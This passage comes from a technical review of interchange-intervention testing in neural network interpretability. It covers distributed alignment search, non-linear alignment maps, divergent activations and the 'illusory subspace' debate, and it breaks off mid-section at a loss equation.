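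A map built from swaps assigns values only to realised states, so it can't be surjective if a high-level variable has a value that no input realises. In the addition example with six accepted inputs, no network state stands for S = 3 or S = 4. The groups and maps then don't meet Geiger and colleagues' definition of an alignment, and even a perfect score can't prove constructive abstraction. If the network also accepts inputs such as (1, 2) and (2, 2), the definition gives S = 3 and S = 4 a state, and the tester only needs to run those inputs.

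Removing the unrealised values from the high-level model can break its mechanisms. For example, if S can only be 0, 1 or 2, it has no valid value when an intervention sets both P and Q to 2. Capping the sum at 2 gives S a value, but the capped model always outputs 0, so a network that really adds would fail when a swap raised the sum to 3. Removing values is harmless only if the remaining mechanisms never produce them, whatever we do to the other variables.

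A combination of values doesn't have to occur on any single input. The groups are separate, so the network can hold one group in a state from one input and another group in a state from a second input. High-level variables that share low-level variables can't be set independently in this way. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a 100 by 100 grid of black and white pixels, where one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. Each count can run from 0 to 5,000, but the halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. No pixel setting corresponds to changing one count and leaving the other free, so strong abstraction fails.

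### Matching outputs with the wrong mechanisms

IIA compares only final outputs, so a high-level model can get a perfect score even if some of its parts don't exist in the network. The definitions in the table also compare intermediate variables, except for interchange abstraction when its outputs don't include them.

The simplest case is a variable that affects nothing. We can add a variable W, "the first and third shapes match", to the equality model, give it no influence on the answer, and align it with neurons that the network ignores. Swapping W then changes neither the high-level model's answer nor the network's. Every swap of W passes, alone or together with other variables, even if those neurons are zero on every input.

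Variables that do affect the output can also be wrong. Suppose a network takes two truth values, p and q, and has four hidden neurons, each of which is 1 if both p and q are true and 0 otherwise. The network outputs True if at least three of the neurons are 1. The tester's high-level model has the same last step, but its first variable, A, copies p, its second, B, copies q, and only the other two, C1 and C2, compute whether both are true.

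All 64 single-variable swaps pass, although two of the four variables are wrong. If p and q are both true on the base input, at least three of the four variables stay true after the swap and at least three neurons stay at 1, so both models output True. On any other base input, at most two variables are true and at most one neuron is 1 after the swap, so both models output False.

There are two ways to catch this error. The first is to swap A and B together from separate sources. Suppose p and q are both true in the base, A is copied from (True, False), and B is copied from (False, True). The high-level model then has all four variables true and predicts True, but the network has only two neurons at 1 and outputs False. The second is to check the neuron for A. It is 0 on both (True, False) and (False, False), but A is true only on the first, so no map from the neuron to A exists. This method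 needs no swaps and also catches W if its neurons are always zero.

Some tests compare intermediate values directly. A locally consistent abstraction checks one computational step at a time. For each high-level variable X, let f be its mechanism, and let g be the part of the network that computes X's neurons from those aligned with X's direct causes. The condition is

$$f\big(\tau(z)\big)=\tau\big(g(z)\big)$$

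where z is the state of the neurons for the direct causes. The tester needs an explicit map τ for this, and usually has to learn it from data. The map for the output must stay fixed, since a learner could otherwise send every output to the same value and make any hypothesis pass.

Local checks reject both W and A in these examples, but they accept some high-level models that swaps reject. Suppose a network computes "both are true" twice, averages the two copies and outputs True if the average is above 0.5. A high-level model with a single variable, aligned with the first copy, passes every local check on ordinary runs. But if a swap changes only the first copy from false to true, the average is 0.5 and the network outputs False, while the high-level model predicts True. Local checks on ordinary runs don't detect that the model omits the second copy, because the two copies always agree on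 those runs.

If the local condition holds exactly for every possible state, agreement at each step carries over to the next, so the whole computation agrees as well. Small errors can grow over many steps, so a local test and an output test can give different results. For example, a simulation of a chaotic pendulum in 32-bit arithmetic closely matches each step of the same simulation in 64-bit arithmetic, but after enough steps the two end in completely different positions. The 32-bit simulation would therefore fail an output test completely despite having only a small error on a local test.

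### Passing a random sample of swaps

A tester who runs only a sample of the swaps can get a perfect score even if some of the other swaps would fail. If a share r of all swaps would fail, the chance that n independent random swaps all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once r is larger than about 3/n. So if n swaps all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

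After 1,000 passes, the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. For the 531,441 double swaps on the equality task, that is still consistent with about 1,600 failures, each of which would refute constructive abstraction. Sampling can show that failures are rare but can't rule them out. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one measure of approximate abstraction, where the tester chooses a distribution over interventions and averages the disagreement. They also mention taking the largest disagreement instead, but a random sample gives little information about that maximum.

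The bound holds only for the distribution the swaps were sampled from, so no number of passes on one distribution can bound the failure rate on inputs from another. In the six-input addition example, only 5 of the 36 swaps of P have a predicted output of 1, so a sample of 100 swaps of P contains about 14 of these informative ones. If all 100 pass, the overall failure rate is below about 3%, but the rate among the informative swaps could still be as high as 19%. It is better to sample the informative swaps separately and report their own bound.

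The swaps also have to be independent. Suppose a tester draws 50 inputs and runs all 2,500 pairs without a failure. If the fault appears only with certain source inputs, the tester has had only 50 chances to draw one. The bound on how common such inputs are is then about 6%, not the 0.12% the formula would give for 2,500 independent swaps.

Finally, the tester must score the alignment on swaps that were not used to choose it. A search over many alignments favours those that happen to do well on its own data, so a pass on that data is not independent evidence. Chang and colleagues use three sets of pairs: one to find candidate neurons, one to calibrate the intervention and one to score the result.

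### When a full pass implies constructive abstraction

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues proved that a perfect score can establish constructive abstraction. They studied networks that judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their high-level model computes the answer through a tree of phrases. For each test, they reduced this model to its inputs, its output and a single intermediate variable N, and aligned N with one vector of activations. If every swap of this vector between two examples in the dataset gives the output the reduced model predicts, the reduced model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

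The proof works because the network and the reduced model can differ only in their outputs, which the swaps have already tested. If an intervention sets N, then N has the right value by construction. Otherwise, the input produces the network's vector, and the map assigns that vector the right value by definition. The result doesn't automatically extend to the full tree, where swapping one phrase should also change the phrases above it.

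The argument relies on several conditions:

- The map is partial and covers only vectors that some example produces. With a total map, an intervention like h = 3 could refute the abstraction after a full pass.
- Every intervention fixes the inputs to a real example.
- Some example realises each value of N. The proof picks a vector for every value, which is possible only if one exists.
- The map is consistent, so no vector stands for two values of N.

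A full pass largely secures consistency. Suppose two examples produce the same vector but give N different values. Swapping in the vector from either example then has the same effect on the network. If all the swaps pass, the high-level model must also predict the same output for both values on every base. The two values therefore make no difference to the output, and the tester can merge them if the mechanisms allow it. If every pair of values of N leads to different outputs on at least one base, a full pass rules out the conflict.

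The 2021 proof also seems to depend on an unstated condition, that interventions do not overwrite ignored neurons. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, an intervention that leaves every high-level state possible translates to doing nothing in the high-level model. They illustrate the problem with a falling object whose kinetic and potential energy depend on its velocity, height and mass. Fixing the mass still allows any pair of energies, so it counts as doing nothing, yet it changes both energies. In a deep network, overwriting a later layer that the alignment ignores also counts as doing nothing, but it can easily change the output. Read literally, the rule would refute almost any alignment with an early layer. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* avoids the problem because its version of constructive abstraction is limited to interventions on whole aligned groups.

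Under the same conditions, the argument extends to several variables if none of them influences another in either model, for example when all their neurons are in one layer. Swapping one variable then leaves the others at their base values, so only the output can disagree. The tester has to swap every combination of variables, taking each variable's value from its own source, since single swaps would miss errors like the one with A and B. If one aligned variable does influence another, the tester must also check the second variable's neurons after each swap of the first.

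The hand-built equality network meets these conditions for interventions on its aligned groups. The neurons aligned with both intermediate variables are in the first hidden layer, the test set contains all 81 inputs, each variable takes both of its values, and the map is consistent. Its perfect score on all single and double swaps therefore proves constructive abstraction, but only with a partial map.

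## Deciding how flexible the alignment map may be

For a trained network, testers usually train the map until the swaps succeed, so the score depends on the map as well as the network. A flexible enough map can compute the predicted answers by itself, and the tester then learns very little about the network from a pass.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, the usual way to find a rotation, resembles ordinary neural network training, except that only the rotation changes. The tester picks a high-level model, a layer of the network and the number of rotated coordinates that each variable gets. The search then repeats four steps:

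1. Draw a batch of swaps. Each consists of a base, a source for every variable to be copied, and the answer that the high-level model gives under that swap.
2. Carry out the distributed interchange intervention at the chosen layer, using the current rotation.
3. Run the remaining layers and read off the probability that the network gives to the high-level model's answer.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that this probability goes up.

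For a single variable Y, the quantity that the search minimizes is the cross-entropy loss

$$L(R)=-\sum_{(b,s)}\log p_N\big(H_{Y\leftarrow Y(s)}(b)\;\big|\;b,\,s,\,R\big)$$

where p_N is the network's probability for an answer after the swap from source s into base b under rotation R. The loss depends only on final answers, so the search would accept any rotation that produces them.

For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues trained each rotation on 640,000 swaps and set aside 19,200 more for testing, but the scores in their results table come from the training swaps. This probably matters little for the equality task, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable angles, too few to memorize 640,000 answers. Their other network, a version of BERT, had 768 activations at the tested position. A rotation of that size has 294,528 angles, and they trained it on at most 24,000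 swaps, so a score of 100% on the training swaps is weaker evidence there.

### A map that does the last step itself

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a tiny circuit that shows how a map can perform part of a computation itself. The circuit solves the hierarchical equality task with two intermediate bits. D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, but nothing later depends on it. D2 is the final answer, computed in one step from all four inputs, and the output copies it.

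The usual high-level model compares Y1 and Y2 in its last step, but the circuit never compares two stored bits. A tester can still relabel the circuit's bits, D1 and D2, as Y1 = D1 and Y2 = "D1 equals D2", which loses no information. To copy Y1 from a source, the tester relabels both states, replaces Y1 and translates back. The translation sets D2 to "Y1 equals Y2", so the map makes the high-level model's final comparison. The circuit only passes on the result, and every swap therefore gives the predicted answer.

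No linear map can do this. Suppose both pairs match in one input and neither matches in another. The answer is True for both inputs, so D2 is 1 in both. Copying Y1 from either input into the other leaves exactly one matching pair, so D2 must drop to 0 in both cases. But a linear swap changes the hidden state by a fixed linear function of the source's state minus the base's state. Exchanging source and base therefore reverses the change, so if D2 falls in one case, it must rise or stay the same in the other.

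### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen in almost any network. Their theorem allows a map to be any invertible function of a layer's activations, and it has five assumptions:

- There are only countably many inputs. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that randomly initialized transformers have this property with probability 1 if activations are exact real numbers.
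- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state from which the network gives that answer, with no ties.
- The network has a neuron for each high-level variable, in an order that fits the high-level model, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, every high-level model that solves the same task passes every swap, including nested ones, under some map.

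The proof constructs the map layer by layer. The hidden states that can arise are countable, so the map can give each one its own code number. It rewrites each state as a list of coordinates, each of which identifies the whole state on its own. The map assigns one coordinate to each high-level variable in that layer and leaves at least one unassigned. To read a variable, we look up which run its coordinate came from and take the variable's value in the high-level model on that run.

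A swap then produces a list with mismatched codes, one from the source and the rest from the base. No unswapped run produces such a list, so the map may translate it back into any hidden state not already assigned to another list. The codes identify both base and source, which together determine the high-level model's prediction, and the map sends the list to a hidden state from which the later layers output that prediction. At least one such state exists by the third assumption, and because the network is continuous there are infinitely many nearby, so an unused one is always available.

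All the predicted answers are therefore stored in the map, and the network only has to read them out. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. Testers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow every map, a pass means nothing. There is no accepted principle for choosing a limit between these extremes.

The theorem proves less than the paper's summary claims, which is that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Its fifth assumption excludes networks that can't do the task. It also proves only that a suitable map exists. The map might be impossible to learn from a limited number of swaps, or useless on swaps it wasn't built for. Those are empirical questions, and the experimental results are mixed.

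### What learned maps can do

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: copying whole neurons, a linear map like the one in distributed alignment search, and a non-linear map consisting of an invertible neural network with up to ten layers. They first tested the maps on hierarchical equality, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons and inputs made of random vectors. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others.

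With linear maps, the high-level model with both equality variables did well in the early layers and much worse in the third, as in the 2023 experiments. With the non-linear map, it scored almost perfectly in all three layers. So the finding that the network holds the two equalities in its first layer but not its third depends on the choice of map. On an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map still got more than 80% of swaps right.

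Another task gives a clearer test, because Sutter and colleagues knew which high-level model was correct. The input is three pairs of vectors, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other two does. One high-level model stores "first and middle pairs both match" and "middle and last pairs both match", and answers True if either holds. A rival stores "middle pair matches" and "first or last pair matches", and answers True only if both hold. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to hold the first model's variables in its second layer. With a linear map, the first model scored about 100% in that layer and the rival about 75%. With a non-linear map, the difference almost disappeared. When they trained a network on the rival instead, the rival scored higher than the first model with a linear map, where the first model scored about 65%, but both had perfect scores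 with a non-linear map.

The best-known result is on indirect object identification, in which a model should complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the person named second in the first sentence is the giver or the receiver in the second sentence. Copying this variable from a text where that person is the receiver should change the answer to "Kristi". Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They swapped half of the rotated or relabelled coordinates in the middle layer and trained each map on a million swaps.

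The non-linear map reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. These models have learned nothing about English or about who gives what to whom, so the map must be doing the task. The swaps must even have corrected the models' mistakes. When base and source have the same pattern, the high-level model predicts the correct answer for the base, so an untrained model that gets the base wrong can pass only if the swap corrects its answer. If the source is the base itself, the swap changes nothing and the mistake remains, so the 100% can't extend to identical pairs that the model gets wrong.

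The test result depends heavily on what the test swaps share with the training swaps. In the main experiment, no text appeared in both sets, but the same names did. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with separate sets of names. They could no longer find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. The paper's main text mentions only that the map failed on new names and omits the trained model's results.

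| Task | What was new in the test swaps | Non-linear map, untrained network | Non-linear map, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, first layer | The vectors | Over 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Indirect object identification | The texts, but not the names | 100% | About 100% |
| Indirect object identification | The texts and the names | No working map found | 100% |

None of the tests in the table used a new value of a high-level variable, because each variable has only two values and the training swaps included both. Another high-level model for hierarchical equality, which stores only the first vector, was tested on new values, because almost every test vector was new. It scored about 50%, or chance, with all three kinds of map. The non-linear map failed even on its own training swaps, scoring at most 55%. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, this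 map got more than 99% of them right. The map that the theorem guarantees probably exists here too, but it is too complicated for a ten-layer network to represent.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

Most testers restrict the map to linear functions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* does so because non-linear maps weaken what a pass certifies. It also gives a practical reason: a linear swap is a projection, so a tester can compare the size of any other edit with the changes that swaps normally make.

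The linear restriction rejects the two-bit circuit, and it picked out the correct high-level model in both networks with a known answer. Another reason to use it is that later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. But networks don't have to store everything that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. They knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. A failed linear search is therefore decent evidence that such a model lacks the variable, but it doesn't prove it.

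A successful linear search can also mislead. In the 2023 BERT experiment, the network judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Geiger and colleagues trained a rotation that found coordinates for "the first word entails the second" with a score of 100%. They then froze that rotation and trained a second one inside the copied coordinates to find the identity of one of the words. It scored 97% to 98%. The coordinates apparently held the two words themselves, and copying both words also copies the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored about 51%, so that network does seem to store the relation rather than the objects. A linear map can also pick out directions that influence the output only when someone patches them.

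### Charging for complexity

Testers could allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers who use probes faced the same choice years ago, because a powerful probe can also learn the task by itself. Sutter and colleagues list several of their proposals, such as measuring how well the probe can memorize arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. Researchers have already applied the first of these to causal abstraction, but the probing debate never settled how much added complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

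Even without a rule for trading map complexity against accuracy, a tester can learn something from how complex a map must be to score well. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn indirect object identification around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start of training onwards, so its score couldn't show when the model learned the task. One-layer and two-layer maps reached that level only later in training. Linear maps followed the model's own accuracy most closely and came near 100% only once training was complete. Training seems to have moved the information into a form that simpler maps can use. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally.

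### Requiring success on new inputs

Philosophers worried about over-flexible maps long before interchange tests existed. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, claims about what an object computes become trivial. David Chalmers and others replied that the object's parts must also have the right causes and effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the old argument, because the maps in the theorem also meet this causal requirement.

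Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the conclusion but deny that it does much harm. On their account, a network implements a high-level model relative to a class of permitted maps. Even if every map is permitted, the map gives real control, because for every change in the high-level model it supplies a change to the network with the matching effect. But an arbitrary map lacks explanatory value. We rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. An algorithm is a good explanation of a network if it supports such predictions, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect it not to when the map bears little relation to how the network works.

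A tester can check such predictions on new inputs, which a flat ban on non-linear maps doesn't require.

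## Checking whether swapped activations ever occur naturally

A swap copies values from one real run of the network into another, and there may be no input that produces this combination. This can happen with any alignment map, even one that copies whole neurons. The later layers may then respond in a way they never do on ordinary inputs, and the tester may take that response as evidence of how the network normally works.

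In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent representations and ask how often interventions create them and when they matter.

### Which sets of states swaps cannot leave

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural states fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Let the source state be c + (r, 0), at the right edge, and the base state c + (0, r), at the top. Copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base gives c + (r, r), which lies √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural state. If the natural states are spread evenly over the disc, about one random swap in ten produces a state outside it.

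Grant and colleagues also prove that swaps of any neurons, alone or together, stay inside a set of natural states only if the set contains every combination of the values that its neurons take. For each value in such a combination, some state in the set has that neuron at that value, so a tester can build the combination by copying in one neuron at a time. If no swap leaves the set, the finished combination must be in it too. Among convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the neurons' axes meet this condition.

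A learned rotation helps if the natural states fill a tilted box, because it can align the axes with the box's sides, but it can't help if they fill a disc, which has no sides.

If testers always copy neurons in fixed groups, they need only every combination of the groups' states to occur on ordinary inputs. The hand-built equality network meets this condition, since all 49 combinations of its two groups' states occur.

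Grant and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention on Llama-based language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and swapping learned directions. They compared the resulting states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that the points of one cloud must travel to turn it into another. All three interventions produced states further from the natural ones than the natural baseline. They add that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods or their findings.

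### Flipping a class through a silent unit

A small network from the same paper shows what can go wrong. Its state has four numbers (a, b, c, d), which feed three ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

- Unit 1 computes 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes b − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes a + b − c − d.

The network adds the three outputs and predicts "class A" if the total is above zero and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states.

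The intervention here is a mean-difference patch, not an interchange swap. It adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the average class-A state minus the average class-B state, to a class-B state, so it can create values that no input produces.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
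| Class B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states flip to class A, as the experimenter hoped. But the first flips only because of unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state of either class. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a hidden pathway. The second flips through unit 1, which the first class-A state also uses, so only the first flip is misleading.

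Grant and colleagues point out that the flip disappears if the experimenter first moves the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural class-A states. That point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its total is 0. However, a state halfway between natural states can also be unnatural. This point is the exact average of the two class-A states, but the network assigns it to class B.

A true swap can also activate unit 3. Copying b from the second class-A state into the first gives (1, 1, 1, 0), on which unit 3 outputs 1. This combination of values does not occur naturally, although each value does on its own.

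### A false pass and a false failure from the same swap

In an appendix, Grant and colleagues describe a layer in which true swaps give the wrong impression. It computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and the sign of y decides the class. On every input h₁ equals h₂, so these two neurons cancel and the class depends on h₃ and h₄. Take two natural states, (1, 1, 1, 1) with y = 1 and (3, 3, −1, −1) with y = −1.

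Suppose a tester claims that neuron 2 holds the class. Copying its value from the negative state into the positive one gives (1, 3, 1, 1), so y = −1. The reverse swap gives (3, 1, −1, −1), so y = 1. Both results match the claim's predictions, so neuron 2 scores 100% on a test set of these two states, although its effect always cancels in ordinary runs.

Suppose another tester correctly claims that neurons 3 and 4 hold the class and that the other two are unimportant. To check the second part, the tester replaces neuron 2 with its value on another input and expects no change. The state is again (1, 3, 1, 1), so the sign flips and the correct claim fails the test. If the tester instead replaces neurons 1 and 2 together with their values from one input, they still cancel and the claim passes. Here too, the result of causal scrubbing depends on whether the unimportant activations come from the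 same input.

Whether the first result is a false pass depends on the claim. The network gives the predicted answer under every swap of neuron 2, which is all that interchange abstraction requires, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally gets its answer from neuron 2. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise when a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

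### Changes that stay dormant until the context changes

A patched state can also behave normally in some contexts and not in others. Grant and colleagues extend their ReLU network with a third class, C, and a context value v from elsewhere in the network. Writing u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the outputs of the three units, the scores are:

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + v − 1

The network outputs the class with the highest score and breaks ties between A and B in favor of A. When the experimenter patches in the first class-B state, only u₃ is active, at 0.5. The scores are then 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and v − 0.5 for C, so the network outputs A, as intended, when v is at most 0.75, and C when v is higher.

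On natural states, u₃ is 0 and C's score is v − 1. For C to win, that score must exceed 0.25 for the first class-A state and both class-B states, which requires v above 1.25. For the second class-A state, it must exceed 0.5, which requires v above 1.5. Grant and colleagues correctly note that no natural state gives C when v is below 1, but this understates the gap. For v between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network outputs C although no natural state would produce it.

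The test would pass if every context had v below 0.75 and fail if every context had v = 1. Either way, the tester would learn little about how the network normally tells A from B. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating interventions in different contexts, but concede that nobody can check every context.

### When an unnatural state does no harm

Many unnatural states make no difference to the output. In the simplest case, the next layer's weights map the change to zero. If W is the weight matrix, h the state and δ the change, then W(h + δ) = Wh whenever Wδ = 0. The set of all such δ is the null space of W. A change within it can't affect anything later unless the network has another route from h to the output.

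Another harmless case is when two variables vary together but later layers use only coarse information about one of them. Suppose a layer stores one variable in a number p and another in a number q, and later layers use only the sign of q. On ordinary inputs, q is about 3 when p is high and about 1 when p is low. Copying q = 1 into a run with high p creates a new combination, but q is still positive, so the output is correct.

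Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. The new combination is a good test of the claim that later layers use only the sign of q, but it is irrelevant to claims about the states the network ordinarily enters. They therefore doubt that anyone can list all harmless divergences without first deciding which claims matter.

They do suggest a rough check for cases where only the output matters. The tester finds the natural states nearest to the patched one, fits a flat surface through them, and computes the difference between the patched state and that surface. The tester then adds this difference to many other states. If no output changes by more than a set tolerance, the divergence counts as harmless. The check can still miss a dormant change if none of the tested states has the context that would activate it.

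### The dispute over illusory subspaces

The longest argument about unnatural states concerns distributed alignment search. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a toy example of a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. They call h₁ disconnected because nothing depends on it, and h₂ dormant because it is 0 on every input but would change the output if it took another value. The signal travels through h₃.

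With a base of 1 and a source of 5, copying h₃ gives the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Suppose we instead copy the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The source and base differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the swap raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when copying h₃, although h₃ keeps its base value.

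Neither patched state occurs naturally, because h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input. This is harmless in (1, 0, 5) because nothing uses h₁, but in (3, 2, 1) the effect depends on a neuron that is otherwise always 0.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. They used the indirect object identification task, with the order of the two names as the variable. Earlier research had traced this information from attention heads in layers 7 and 8 to heads in layers 9 to 11. It travels through the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons that processes each text position separately, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

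An MLP of this kind expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and compresses the result back to 768. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so there are many disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% eliminates the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

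| What was copied | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole state | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that three important attention heads ignore.)

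The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, repeated the search, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is evidence against the idea that the MLP had learned to represent the order of the names.

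They found the same pattern for facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. A learned MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but copying the whole MLP state had a negligible effect. They expect such directions in most MLPs that sit between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how the network represents things, and that a good method should find them. They make three main objections.

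The test for an illusion also rejects the good direction. The test removes a direction's disconnected part and checks whether the effect survives. In the toy network, the connected part of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that copying along it moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as illusory.

This calculation leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length, which is below 1. Copying a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, which Makelov and colleagues used. With the length corrected, the output is 5 and h₃ passes, but so does the misleading direction. The toy network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same connected part, (0, 2, 1) up to length. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate good from bad directions in the toy network, though for a different reason. GPT-2's MLP has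 up to 768 connected dimensions, and there the test did give different results for different directions.

They also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that gets about 91% right, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large reduction in preference can mean little, because if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference roughly halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by half matters even if it can't flip the answer alone. Both arguments seem sound, but nobody who scores swaps by IIA would count 4.2% as a success. A search over 100 dimensions of the MLP raised the rate only to 13%.

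Finally, Wu and colleagues object that the experiments on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction can succeed by always producing the source's answer, which is a trivial high-level model. This seems right, and it makes the factual results much weaker than those on names, which were measured on held-out names and sentence templates.

The two groups almost entirely agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues reran the search on GPT-2, they got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups also agree about the toy network's algebra. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x, with the input copied in two ways. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that the misleading direction looks like the natural one after a suitable rotation. They admit they have no definition of a true explanation, and argue that strong features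 which almost exactly cancel are unlikely to be common.

#### Later work

Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the reply, joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues as an author of the conference version (2024). They keep the word "illusion" but say the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. They recommend searching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

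Grant and colleagues treat the misleading directions as a special case of divergence from natural activations. A dormant direction hardly varies between inputs, so any large change along it produces an unnatural state.

In the most recent paper, *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of swapping along each learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, rather than asking what counts as an illusion. The whole-state swap involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying the parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of copying the whole. Copying one part can have a larger effect than copying the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

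The toy network is linear, so the sum is exact. Moving from x = 1 to x = 5 changes the output by 4. The misleading direction contributes 4, its perpendicular partner in the plane of h₁ and h₂ contributes −4, and h₃ contributes 4. The single direction with the largest effect changes the output by about 8.3, more than twice the effect of the whole state, so a search that always rewards larger effects would select it over h₃.

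Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses throughout. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of this kind, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state swaps. Just before the output, the learned effects came close to the whole input's effect across fourteen models once the training objective targeted that effect instead of rewarding larger ones, with nothing else changed. Much of what looked like a cleaner location for a concept therefore came from the objective.

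By this standard the MLP direction in GPT-2 is suspect, since it reduces the preference by 46.7% while the whole state gives −8%. The residual stream direction also has a larger effect than its whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), but there the whole state's effect is large. Neuron 2 in the cancelling example is suspect too, because copying neurons 1 and 2 together changes nothing. Comparing a part with the whole doesn't settle whether two cancelling parts are real variables. Wu and colleagues can fairly say that they are, for the purpose of predicting what the network would do under an intervention.

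### Pulling patched states towards natural ones

Instead of checking for unnatural states afterwards, a tester can train the alignment to avoid them. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced earlier. For each swap, the tester works out which values the high-level variables should have afterwards, collects natural states in which they have those values, and averages them. If ĥ is the patched state and h* this average, the loss is

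$$L_{CL}=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h-h^*\rVert^2-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h^*}{\lVert\hat h\rVert\,\lVert h^*\rVert}$$

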